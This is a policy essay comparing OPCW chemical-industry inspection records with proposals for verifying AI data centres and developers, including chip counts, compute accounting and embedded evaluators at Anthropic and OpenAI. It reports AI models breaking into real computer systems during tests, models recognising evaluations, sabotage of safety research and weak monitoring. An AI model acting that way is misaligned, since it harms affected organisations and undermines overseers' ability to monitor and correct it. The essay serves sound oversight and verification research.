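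Now suppose that the Director-General asks about all 550 cases. Honest states clear up nine out of ten of theirs, which leaves 50, while cheating states explain away one in ten, which leaves 45. Cheating sites' share of the remaining uncertainties rises to 47 per cent. The real proportions are unknown, but this share will rise as long as honest states find it easier than cheating states to produce genuine evidence.

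The neutral reading is therefore better when the inspectors write the report, and suspicion becomes more reasonable as the state runs out of chances to explain. The British warning may help persuade companies to keep good records, but it treats the entry as if clarification had already failed. If governments generally read the entry that way, team leaders would have a reason to leave it out whenever they expected a political row, and the Director-General would lose the chance to resolve the question quietly.

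## What the inspection record shows

OPCW inspectors recorded no uncertainties at 200 industry inspections in 2024, meaning they never reported being unable to confirm a point they had come to verify. They recorded issues requiring further attention at 11 inspections and asked for further information in the next declaration at 108. The table also gives figures for other years, with a dash where a count is missing.

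| Year | Industry inspections | Uncertainties | Inspections with issues | Inspections with requests | Sites found not open to inspection | Inspections with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 241 | 0 (partly inferred) | 10 | – | 7 | 11 |
| 2016 | 241 | 0 (partly inferred) | 19 | – | 4 | 11 |
| 2017 | 241 | 0 (partly inferred) | 23 | – | 9 | 10 |
| 2018 | 241 | 0 (partly inferred) | 13 | 180 | 5 | 9 |
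| 2019 | 241 | 0 | – | – | – | 6 |
| 2020 | 82 | 0 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 2021 | 80 | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |
| 2022 | 160 | 0 (to mid-October) | – | – | – | 0 |
| 2023 | 196 | 0 | 10 | 116 | 2 | 1 |
| 2024 | 200 | 0 | 11 | 108 | 3 | 6 |
| 2025 | 200 | – | – | – | – | – |

The counts of issues for 2015 and 2016 come from the OPCW (2016) and the OPCW (2017). The total of 24 for 2017 included one inspection related to chemical weapons, which leaves 23 in industry, according to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2017* (2018). Inspectors also made 152 requests for further information that year, but one inspection can produce several requests, so the figure is not comparable with later ones. All 13 inspections with issues in 2018 were industry inspections, according to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019).

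The Director-General told the Executive Council that inspectors had completed all 200 visits planned for 2025, in 39 countries, but gave no counts of marks. The OPCW plans 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Travel costs and poor security in some countries may prevent it from completing the 2026 programme.

No year in the table has a known uncertainty. The OPCW's *Review of the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) states that the Secretariat reported no uncertainties for the two lower-risk classes from 1997 to October 2022, across 521 inspections of Schedule 3 sites and 2,466 of other chemical production facilities. For Schedule 1 facilities and Schedule 2 sites, it states this only for the period since the previous review, in 2018. The Secretariat reported meeting the aims of every inspection from 2015 to 2018, which implies that there were no uncertainties then either.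 It is unclear whether inspectors recorded any at the more sensitive Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites before 2015.

### Where inspectors find errors

Inspectors recorded issues at 86 of 1,360 inspections, or about 6 per cent, in the six years with counts. The yearly share varied between 4 and 10 per cent without a clear trend. Even if the underlying rate had stayed constant, there would be about a one-in-seven chance of this much variation.

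The share of inspections with requests for further information fell from 75 per cent in 2018 to 54 per cent in 2024. Companies and governments may have become better at filling in declarations. But the Secretariat also revised its report templates and introduced new inspection software during this period, so inspectors may simply record small errors differently.

The figures for 2017 and 2018 also show which classes of site the issues came from.

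| Class | Inspections, 2017–2018 | With issues | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 facilities | 22 | 2 | 9% |
| Schedule 2 sites | 84 | 20 | 24% |
| Schedule 3 sites | 38 | 3 | 8% |
| Other chemical production facilities | 338 | 11 | 3% |

Inspectors were about seven times as likely to record an issue at a Schedule 2 site as at an "other chemical production facility". One probable reason is that Schedule 2 declarations contain more figures that can be wrong. Another is that inspectors there have four days instead of one and a stronger right to see records, so they are more likely to notice an error. The counts alone don't show how much each reason contributes.

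Inspectors discover some declaration errors only when they arrive. In 2024 they visited three sites that were not open to inspection, because of mistakes in the declarations. This happened 14 times in 2010 and between two and nine times in each later year with a count. The Secretariat selects sites from the declarations, so these visits can reveal a site that should not be on the list, but never one that a government has left off.

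Trade figures provide a check that doesn't depend on visits, because the exporting and importing countries both declare the same shipments. According to the OPCW, states declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold for 2023, and the two sides' figures disagreed in 567 of them (70 per cent). Most of these discrepancies are probably clerical, since two customs offices can easily classify or date a shipment differently. Still, they suggest that national figures are much less reliable than one might think from the small number of issues.

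### What zero uncertainties can prove

A run of 200 inspections without an uncertainty is still consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, or three uncertainties a year. If each inspection has a probability *p* of producing an uncertainty, the probability of seeing none in *n* inspections is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the highest plausible rate, which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

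The longer record gives a much lower limit. Inspectors recorded no uncertainties in 3,270 inspections of Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities, counting those up to October 2022 and those in 2023 and 2024. The limit for these two classes is therefore about 0.09 per cent of inspections.

These limits apply to how often inspectors record an uncertainty, not how often sites break the treaty. To work out a limit on violations, we would also need to know how often an inspection of a cheating site ends in an uncertainty. The next table shows the largest share of cheating sites consistent with the record under different assumptions about that rate.

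| Chance that inspecting a cheating site produces an uncertainty | Largest plausible share of cheating sites, from 200 inspections | Largest plausible share, from 3,270 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% | 0.09% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 15% | 0.9% |
| 1% | No limit | 9% |

If inspections usually expose cheating, a clean record means that cheating at declared sites must be very rare. But if a competent cheater can nearly always satisfy the inspectors, even thousands of clean inspections would be consistent with violations at one site in eleven. The real detection rate is unknown, because measuring it would require inspecting a set of sites where cheating was known to be happening.

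The inspected sites are also not quite the random sample that the calculation assumes, because the Secretariat considers risk when it selects Schedule 2 sites, and the results are not quite independent, because many inspections share the same host government and escorts. All the Schedule 3 sites that inspectors had never visited by late 2022 were in one country, which has so many sites that the treaty's annual maximum prevents inspectors from reaching them quickly. Clean inspections elsewhere are weak evidence about those sites.

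### Why inspectors record so few problems

The simplest explanation is that the sites comply, and most of them probably do. A government with a secret weapons programme has little reason to put it in a factory that it has reported to the OPCW. Many declared plants would also be poor places for one. The OPCW found that Schedule 3 plants are usually hard to convert to making other scheduled chemicals, and that some other chemical production facilities can make only what they were designed for. Others can make a wider range of chemicals, so their compliance is harder to take for granted.

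But compliance cannot explain why inspectors recorded no uncertainties at all, because an honest company can also lose its records or refuse to open a room. If this left a gap in the evidence at just one inspection in 500, inspectors would have had about six or seven uncertainties to record in 3,270 inspections, and the chance of none would be about one in 700. Either hosts almost always fill such gaps, or inspectors need very little evidence to be satisfied, or they avoid recording uncertainties.

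There is some evidence that hosts and inspectors settle most questions on site. The UK government reported that all five inspections it received in 2025 ended without "any unresolved issues", and that the OPCW had praised the cooperation at every site. Three of the inspections were at industrial sites, including one with sampling. The other two were at Porton Down, at Britain's Schedule 1 facility and its store of old chemical weapons. Escorts may have cleared up the inspectors' questions before they left, but the record would look the same if nobody had asked a difficult question. Three industrial inspections are also too few to establish much, since by the same reasoning as above they are consistent with problems at up to 63 per cent of visits.

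The worldwide figures are better evidence that problems get settled. At more than half of the inspections in 2024, the team found something to correct, but it was usually small enough for the state to fix in its next declaration. The OPCW reported that inspectors recorded no uncertainties during the inspections, so enquiries by the Director-General after the visits cannot explain the zero. If hosts resolved any serious doubts, they must have done so before the team finished its report.

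The OPCW Secretariat could test this explanation by publishing how many times a year inspectors notify headquarters of an ambiguity they cannot resolve. A large number alongside zero uncertainties would mean that many doubts raised at the plant do not appear in the final report. The Secretariat already has this information, and yearly totals would not identify any company.

Inspectors may also find little because their mandate keeps them away from the places where they would find problems. At most commercial inspections, they need the host's agreement to see records or go beyond the declared plant. Only six of the 200 inspections in 2024 involved sampling and analysis. At the other 194, inspectors relied on what they saw, read and heard to conclude that there were no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals.

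Sampling was uncommon even before the pandemic. From 2015 to 2024, inspectors used it in 55 of 1,923 inspections, or about 3 per cent. Yet the OPCW describes it as an "objective and powerful" way to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. The Secretariat expected to return to routine sampling in 2023, but it sampled at only one site that year. Sampling is possible on short visits. Inspectors took samples at two other chemical production facilities in 2017 and two more in 2018, and finished all four inspections within 24 hours.

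A narrow mandate explains the small number of issues better than it explains the lack of uncertainties. Inspectors recorded far more issues at Schedule 2 sites, where they have more time and access. They might well find more errors elsewhere if they had the same rights. But they have recorded no uncertainties at Schedule 2 sites since the 2018 review either, and none at Schedule 1 facilities, where inspections have no fixed time limit. Refusals of access should make uncertainties more common. A narrow mandate could produce zero uncertainties only if inspectors generally accepted whatever they were allowed to see as enough.

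That could happen if they considered the mark too serious to use, because some governments, including Britain's, treat it as a sign of non-compliance. A team leader could instead describe a refusal under the heading of cooperation and conclude that the remaining evidence is sufficient. The Secretariat may also apply a strict test. In its 2023 review, it wrote that there had been no uncertainties "as specified in the Verification Annex", so its confidential reports may still contain lesser doubts.

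Governments are similarly reluctant to use formal procedures against each other. The treaty lets a state ask the Executive Council to obtain clarification from another state, but no state used this procedure between 1997 and October 2022. States preferred to discuss their concerns privately. Inspectors therefore work in an organisation whose members rarely accuse one another officially, but this doesn't prove that inspectors hold back, since they are employed by the OPCW and not by any government.

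None of this evidence is conclusive. The count is most likely zero because hosts settle nearly all serious questions and inspectors set a high threshold for recording the rest. It is less likely that the evidence was complete at all of the more than 3,000 inspections. The low number of issues probably has more to do with general compliance and how little inspectors can check in a day.

### What wider access found in Syria

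Syria joined the Convention in 2013 under special conditions. The UN Security Council required it to give OPCW personnel immediate access to any site or person that the organisation considered important. In 2016 the Executive Council ordered regular inspections of two facilities of Syria's military research centre, the SSRC. These inspections were to include sampling and "full and unfettered access to all buildings at these sites".

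A special OPCW team examined Syria's declaration of its weapons programme. By late 2022 it had interviewed 43 people, made 39 visits to 14 sites and collected 164 samples. Under this pressure, Syria had amended its declaration 20 times by the end of 2024, adding a weapons production facility, four research facilities and activities involving six chemical warfare agents that it had not previously declared. By then the OPCW had raised 26 issues about the declaration, and 19 remained unresolved.

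Syria did not always honour these rights. According to the OPCW, the two sides held no full consultations between April 2021 and October 2023, mainly because Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert. Even when inspectors gained access, their questions were not always resolved. In November 2018 they detected a Schedule 2 chemical at Barzah, one of the two SSRC facilities, and six years later Syria had still not provided enough information to close the matter.

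Access improved after the Syrian government fell in December 2024. From March 2025 to March 2026, OPCW teams visited 20 locations, at least two of which Syria may have to declare. A sample from one undeclared location tested positive for a chemical warfare agent, and samples from another contained signs of nerve agents. The new authorities also handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents.

New problems arose despite Syria's cooperation. In January 2026 a team went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders that might have been chemical weapons, but they were gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed a month earlier and reportedly destroyed by a local scrapyard. On 10 March 2026 the OPCW still listed 19 of the 26 issues as unresolved, the same number as at the end of 2024. More than 100 locations may have played a part in the old programme, so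 better access has given inspectors more to investigate, but it has not so far helped them close any of the issues.

The OPCW investigated Syria so closely because it already had strong reasons for suspicion, and its investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons. A search that starts from such evidence will find more than one that starts from a list of formaldehyde plants. The findings in Syria are therefore not evidence that inspectors would find as much in ordinary factories if they had the same access, and they can't be used to estimate how much inspectors miss there now.

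The counts also measure different things. An issue in Syria concerns a government's declaration of its weapons programme and can involve large quantities of chemical agents or munitions, while an issue at an ordinary plant may be a wrong production figure. The Syrian total comes from more than a decade of work on one country, whereas each industry inspection lasts a few days at most. Investigators in Syria also interviewed people, visited repeatedly and took far more samples, so it is impossible to tell how much they found because of wider access alone.

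Syria is more useful as evidence of whether the Secretariat is willing to report serious doubts. The Secretariat has told the Executive Council for years that Syria's declaration cannot be considered accurate and complete. But the Council had ordered the Director-General to report any "unresolved doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties" about Syria at every session. In an industry inspection, the team leader and the Director-General have to decide for themselves whether a doubt is serious enough to report, and they may be more reluctant to report it when nobody has asked them to.

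A fairer test of wider access would compare similar factories. The Secretariat could choose at random which Schedule 2 inspections include sampling, then compare how many issues and uncertainties inspectors record with and without it. With about 45 Schedule 2 inspections a year, a small or moderate difference would take several years to detect, but the result would be much better evidence about ordinary industry than the Syrian case is.

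## What a visit to an AI facility would check, and what access exists now

Inspectors could visit two kinds of AI facility. Data centres house the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. Developers' offices house the staff who design the models, test them and decide when to release them. The two may belong to different companies and be in different countries. If AI mandates named a single site, as chemical ones do, a team sent to count chips at a data centre could not also question the developer's safety staff at its offices.

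*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research institute RAND, divides verification into checks on declared and undeclared uses of computing. For declared uses, inspectors have to confirm that the company trained its models as it claims and that the models have the required properties, such as a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. For undeclared uses, they have to account for all the computing at known data centres and check that there are no hidden ones. A visit can help with everything except finding hidden data centres, since inspectors can only visit places they know about.

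| Claim | Where to check it | What inspectors would need | What else they might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declared chips are there | Data centre | The inventory, access to the racks, serial numbers | Size and layout of the cluster, cooling, security |
| The chips did only the declared work | Data centre and developer | Job logs, power readings, code, training data, saved copies of the model | Training methods and the model itself |
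| The model got the reported test results | Developer | The exact version tested, the questions and settings, a chance to repeat the test | Abilities of unreleased models, dangerous answers |
| The safeguards work | Developer | Monitoring systems, incident records, staff, permission to attack the safeguards | Weaknesses that an attacker could use, customers' data |

A developer's secrets become more valuable later in the development process. A competitor would gain little from knowing the number of chips in a rack, but a great deal from a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model.

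Several proposals borrow from the chemical inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for audits of major data centres, with challenge inspections when someone suspects a site of exceeding an agreed computing limit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would inspect only the largest clusters and design the visits to protect trade secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws lessons from the OPCW but warns that every such analogy has significant limitations.

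### Counting the chips

Of the four checks, a chip count most resembles a chemical inspection. The company declares each chip's serial number and position, and the inspectors compare the list with the racks. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate this as highly feasible and estimate it could be ready in less than a year.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips and 1 per cent of the entries are false, perhaps because 1,000 of the chips are in another building. By the rule of three, inspectors would need about 300 random checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry.

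At two minutes each, these checks would take one pair of inspectors about ten hours. The 1 per cent and the two minutes are illustrative assumptions, and the total depends heavily on the 1 per cent.

| Share of entries that are false | Random checks needed | Time for one pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |

The size of the site hardly affects the number of checks needed, and 299 would also be enough for a million chips. Two pairs could finish in five hours, well within the single working day that most chemical inspections allow.

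The check would probably take more than ten hours. Comparing a sample of inventory entries with the racks only reveals listed chips that are missing. To find unlisted chips, the team would also have to choose rack positions at random and look them up in the inventory, which would take another 299 checks and ten hours. The chips also sit inside servers, and opening a server may interrupt a job that has been running for weeks. Inspectors could read the serial numbers through software in seconds, but they would then be relying on the host's own computers to report them correctly.

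A false entry in the chip list would not prove cheating, because a technician might have replaced a broken chip the week before and forgotten to update the list. The inspectors would have to ask about it, much as OPCW inspectors ask about an unlabelled drum.

The count also covers only the day of the visit. A company with several days' notice could bring chips back from another building and remove them afterwards. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the parties jointly monitor the gates through which chips enter and leave, and they think this monitoring could be ready within two years. Together, the count and the gate monitoring would give inspectors a reliable estimate of the site's computing power.

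### Reconstructing what the chips did

Finding out what the chips have been doing is much harder. A natural approach is to adapt the mass balance that OPCW inspectors use for chemicals. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. The figures balance if the company's declared jobs account for 200 million of those hours, and repairs and idle time account for the other 16 million.

Unlike the amount of chemical in a tonne of thiodiglycol, however, the amount of computation in a chip-hour varies with how well the software keeps the chip busy. If a job needed 60 million chip-hours and the company declared 70 million, the balance would still hold, but the extra 10 million could keep about 4,600 chips working on something else for the whole 90 days. Inspectors could detect this only if they knew how efficiently the job should have run. Baker and colleagues list estimating that efficiency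 among the problems that still need research, along with predicting how much power a given job should draw.

Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared training job. They would take a copy of the model that the company saved during training, run the next short stretch with the declared code and data, and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. A match would be strong evidence that the training happened as described. But the inspectors would need the code, the data, the weights and a separate group of chips that both sides trusted. Baker and colleagues also want tests for code and data designed to fool such a check.

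Sampling the logs the way inspectors sample the chips often fails, and one recent search shows why. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model was asked and what it did.

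The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and found a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude's review of those turned up no further incidents of similar severity.

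If each of the four incidents was in a single transcript, a random sample of 299 from the 481 million would have had about a 1 in 400,000 chance of including any of them. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, inspectors would have to read about 254 million transcripts, or just over half. Reading only the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, at two minutes each, would take one person about 150 years of full-time work. The practical solution is to have an AI model read them, but inspectors would have to trust the company's model or bring their own.

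Sampling works for chips because misdeclaring 1 per cent of them leaves 1,000 false entries to find. But a single transcript among hundreds of millions can matter, and a sample would probably miss it. Transcripts are also harder to check than serial numbers, because the reader has to judge whether a model knew it was attacking a real system. Anthropic's July search missed the fourth incident because the set it searched did not include the relevant transcripts. Inspectors who sampled a host's logs would have the same problem, and a larger sample from an incomplete set would not solve it.

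*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with the weapons covered by older treaties, for which trained experts could rely on physical measurements. Its example is two Russian missiles that looked identical from outside but had different warheads, and only one was banned. No comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

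Physical measurements help with the narrower question of whether the chips were busy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that power use, heat and network traffic give some clues to what a data centre is doing. It would combine these measurements with tamper-proof cameras, monitoring features in the chips and on-site inspectors to provide reasonable assurance. The draft would have states accept continuous verification at declared clusters. The commentary cites American slaughterhouses as a precedent, since they may not operate unless government food inspectors are present.

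Most of the technical tools are unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both the chip features and the external sensors until researchers make substantial progress. They consider staff interviews and whistleblower programmes closer to ready, but it is unclear how well these work against people prepared to lie.

### Checking tests and safeguards

At a developer's offices, inspectors might want to confirm that a model could not help someone build a weapon, or that it failed a test of hacking ability. They would first need to establish that the company had tested the same version it uses or sells. The software around the model also matters, because it can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, as Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face argued in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Solaiman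 added that reproducing a test may require access to the model's weights.

Repeating the test on the finished model may still miss the main dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Much depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, concludes that outside evaluators need the same access as employees.

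Inspectors would need evidence of how safeguards fail in order to check them. A monitor may flag little harmful behaviour because the models behave well or because it misses most of what they do wrong. Inspectors could tell which by staging attacks and reading about past failures, but what they learned would also help anyone planning a real attack.

A more basic obstacle is that AI companies have nothing like a chemical declaration. A government that declares a thiodiglycol plant has to fill in set fields, and inspectors can check whether each one is correct. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026)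 tries to fill part of this gap by asking developers to state their safety claims so that evaluators can try to confirm or disprove them.

### Who can get in now

Some outsiders already have access to AI companies, though none of the present arrangements is an international inspection.

| Arrangement | Status | What it opens up |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Voluntary | Most internal tools and systems |
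| Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | Voluntary | Selected models, training records and tests |
| European Commission under the EU's AI Act | Law, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | General-purpose models on the EU market |
| Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act | Draft US bill | The inside of AI companies |

All the voluntary arrangements are with developers and cover how models behave and how well the safeguards work. None includes an independent count of the chips in a data centre.

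### METR at Anthropic

Six METR employees at Anthropic have the widest access. Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* by the Japanese news editor Kanehiro Akinai (春夏冬, 2026), the six have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

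Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the internal design of its models. It argues that the design usually has little relevance to risk and that a leak would be damaging because evaluators also work with other companies. Anthropic staff can still share design details with explicit approval when they matter. METR keeps the six employees involved separate from its other employees.

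Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, and it has the final say on which information falls into those categories. METR may say publicly what access it had and whether it thought a redaction was justified. Anthropic gives its other evaluators fewer rights. At the lowest of its three levels of access, the company decides what to show for a narrow study, and evaluators need its approval to publish.

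METR's earlier work at Anthropic gives an idea of how long such assessments take. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff studied one question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The study took about 140 working days of labour, nearly eight times the average for an OPCW inspection of a Schedule 2 site.

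METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left researchers at both organisations uncertain. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe most of what was redacted, but readers can't check its reasoning.

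In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August 2026 report, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Even with better access, deciding where the threshold lay still required judgement.

In a smaller METR review published on 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from models pursuing their own goals was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to safeguards or training. They did not trust the report's methods to reliably detect a higher risk if there were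 one.

The internal version included examples of worrying behaviour by models and of how the monitoring systems had responded. Anthropic had left these out of the public version. After reading them, the reviewers concluded that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that two ways a model might sabotage safety research were riskier. They recommended that Anthropic publish four pieces of the withheld information and have someone test the whole monitoring system by attacking it.

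Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. It had no more power over the longer assessment, yet it removed most of the key evidence from the published version. How much the public can read evidently depends on the evaluators' findings as well as the formal terms.

Critics object that a company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, citing its small staff, its social ties to AI companies and its lack of any authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last point is hard to dispute. A treaty obliges the inspected state to admit OPCW inspectors, who would have the same weakness if they entered plants at the company's invitation.

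### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026). Each organisation has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team is investigating whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

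Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff may examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' written reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what it got and how any refusals affected its conclusions.

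OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, so the public will learn nothing from this assessment about the models that outsiders are least able to examine. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. By contrast, no third party can rule on such disputes during a chemical inspection.

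*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a further restriction on Apollo, which may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The effect is similar to that of the OPCW procedure for disputed questions.

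Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as an employee. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Still, the terms have loosened in a year. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing.

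### European law and American bills

The European Commission is the only body in the table with legal powers of its own. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026).

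Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model, including its source code, through a software interface or other technical means. The request must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline for providing access. The request is a kind of written mandate, but Article 92 does not mention entering a data centre or limit how long an evaluation may last. It is also unsettled how far the Act applies to a company's internal testing. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the Act.

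Three major AI proposals were before the US Congress on 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and none is law. All three would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which already hosts OPCW inspectors through BIS, and would let the government block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

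The companies have also tried to shape the rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, another of the three proposals. He considers it stronger than that act in some ways and weaker in others. Anthropic also aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators inside companies, including who would pay them and what access they would have.

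## How narrow the mandate of an AI visit should be

Governments have not agreed on any international inspections of AI facilities, and proposals differ widely on how much inspectors should see. At the narrow end, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that inspectors might look only at randomly chosen chips or racks, to check for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. At the broad end, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips and limit AI work at these sites to approved uses, such as running old models.

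How much inspectors need to see depends on the rule they are checking. Baker and colleagues point out that checking a cap on how many chips a state may own requires only a declaration and a search for hidden clusters, because it doesn't matter what the chips do. If the rule bans certain kinds of training, inspectors also have to find out how much of the computing went into training, and then examine that part.

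### The case for a narrow mandate

The first argument for a narrow mandate is that access exposes secrets. States fear that rivals will find weaknesses in their military or industrial systems, and companies fear losing the ideas that keep them ahead. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) notes that human inspectors can remember whatever they see, whereas both sides can check in advance that a computer program will keep nothing beyond the agreed result. Even *An International Agreement*, which proposes very wide access, lists leaks of sensitive information among its drawbacks.

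But a wide mandate doesn't have to expose the most valuable secrets. A job record can show when a job ran and on how many chips without revealing the model's weights. Harack proposes running checks with confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that lets a program process data without revealing it. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated an exchange in which each side's data stayed private. Harack warns, however, that this technology was not designed to withstand a determined attack by a country like the United States or China. The secrecy argument is therefore probably stronger for inspections between rival powers than for inspections within one country.

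A second argument is that governments and companies will accept only a limited burden. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control during the Cold War. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, took thirteen years from its founding to settle its model inspection agreement.

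Governments have also sometimes accepted much more. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile factories, with continuous monitoring of the gates. In the 1990s, 61 states helped negotiate wider access for nuclear inspectors, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997). These cases suggest that governments can accept demanding inspections if they know the limits in advance and their rivals are subject to the same demands.

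The third argument is that most of the risk lies in what states declare. Chemical inspections focus mainly on declarations, and the UK government (2016) tells companies that an inspection essentially checks whether their declaration is accurate. Large AI clusters are hard to hide, so visits to the biggest declared sites should cover much of the computing power that matters.

The weakness of this argument is that an AI cluster can change its use much faster than a chemical plant. Converting a plant usually means cleaning equipment and bringing in new raw materials, while a data centre only has to start a different program. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required. By its estimate, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take two years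 to reach this limit. If the work could be spread over more chips without losing efficiency, 10,000 of them would take only about 28 hours.

A banned run could also be hard to find afterwards. It would use about 280,000 chip-hours, or 1.3 per cent of the 21.6 million that 10,000 chips provide in 90 days. Training leaves no residue on the racks for inspectors to sample. Power readings are not conclusive either, because *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that other work can draw power in the same pattern.

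The level of the limit matters a great deal. If it were 10^26 operations, the same 10,000 chips would need about 117 days to reach it, so inspectors who visited every three months could catch a run in progress.

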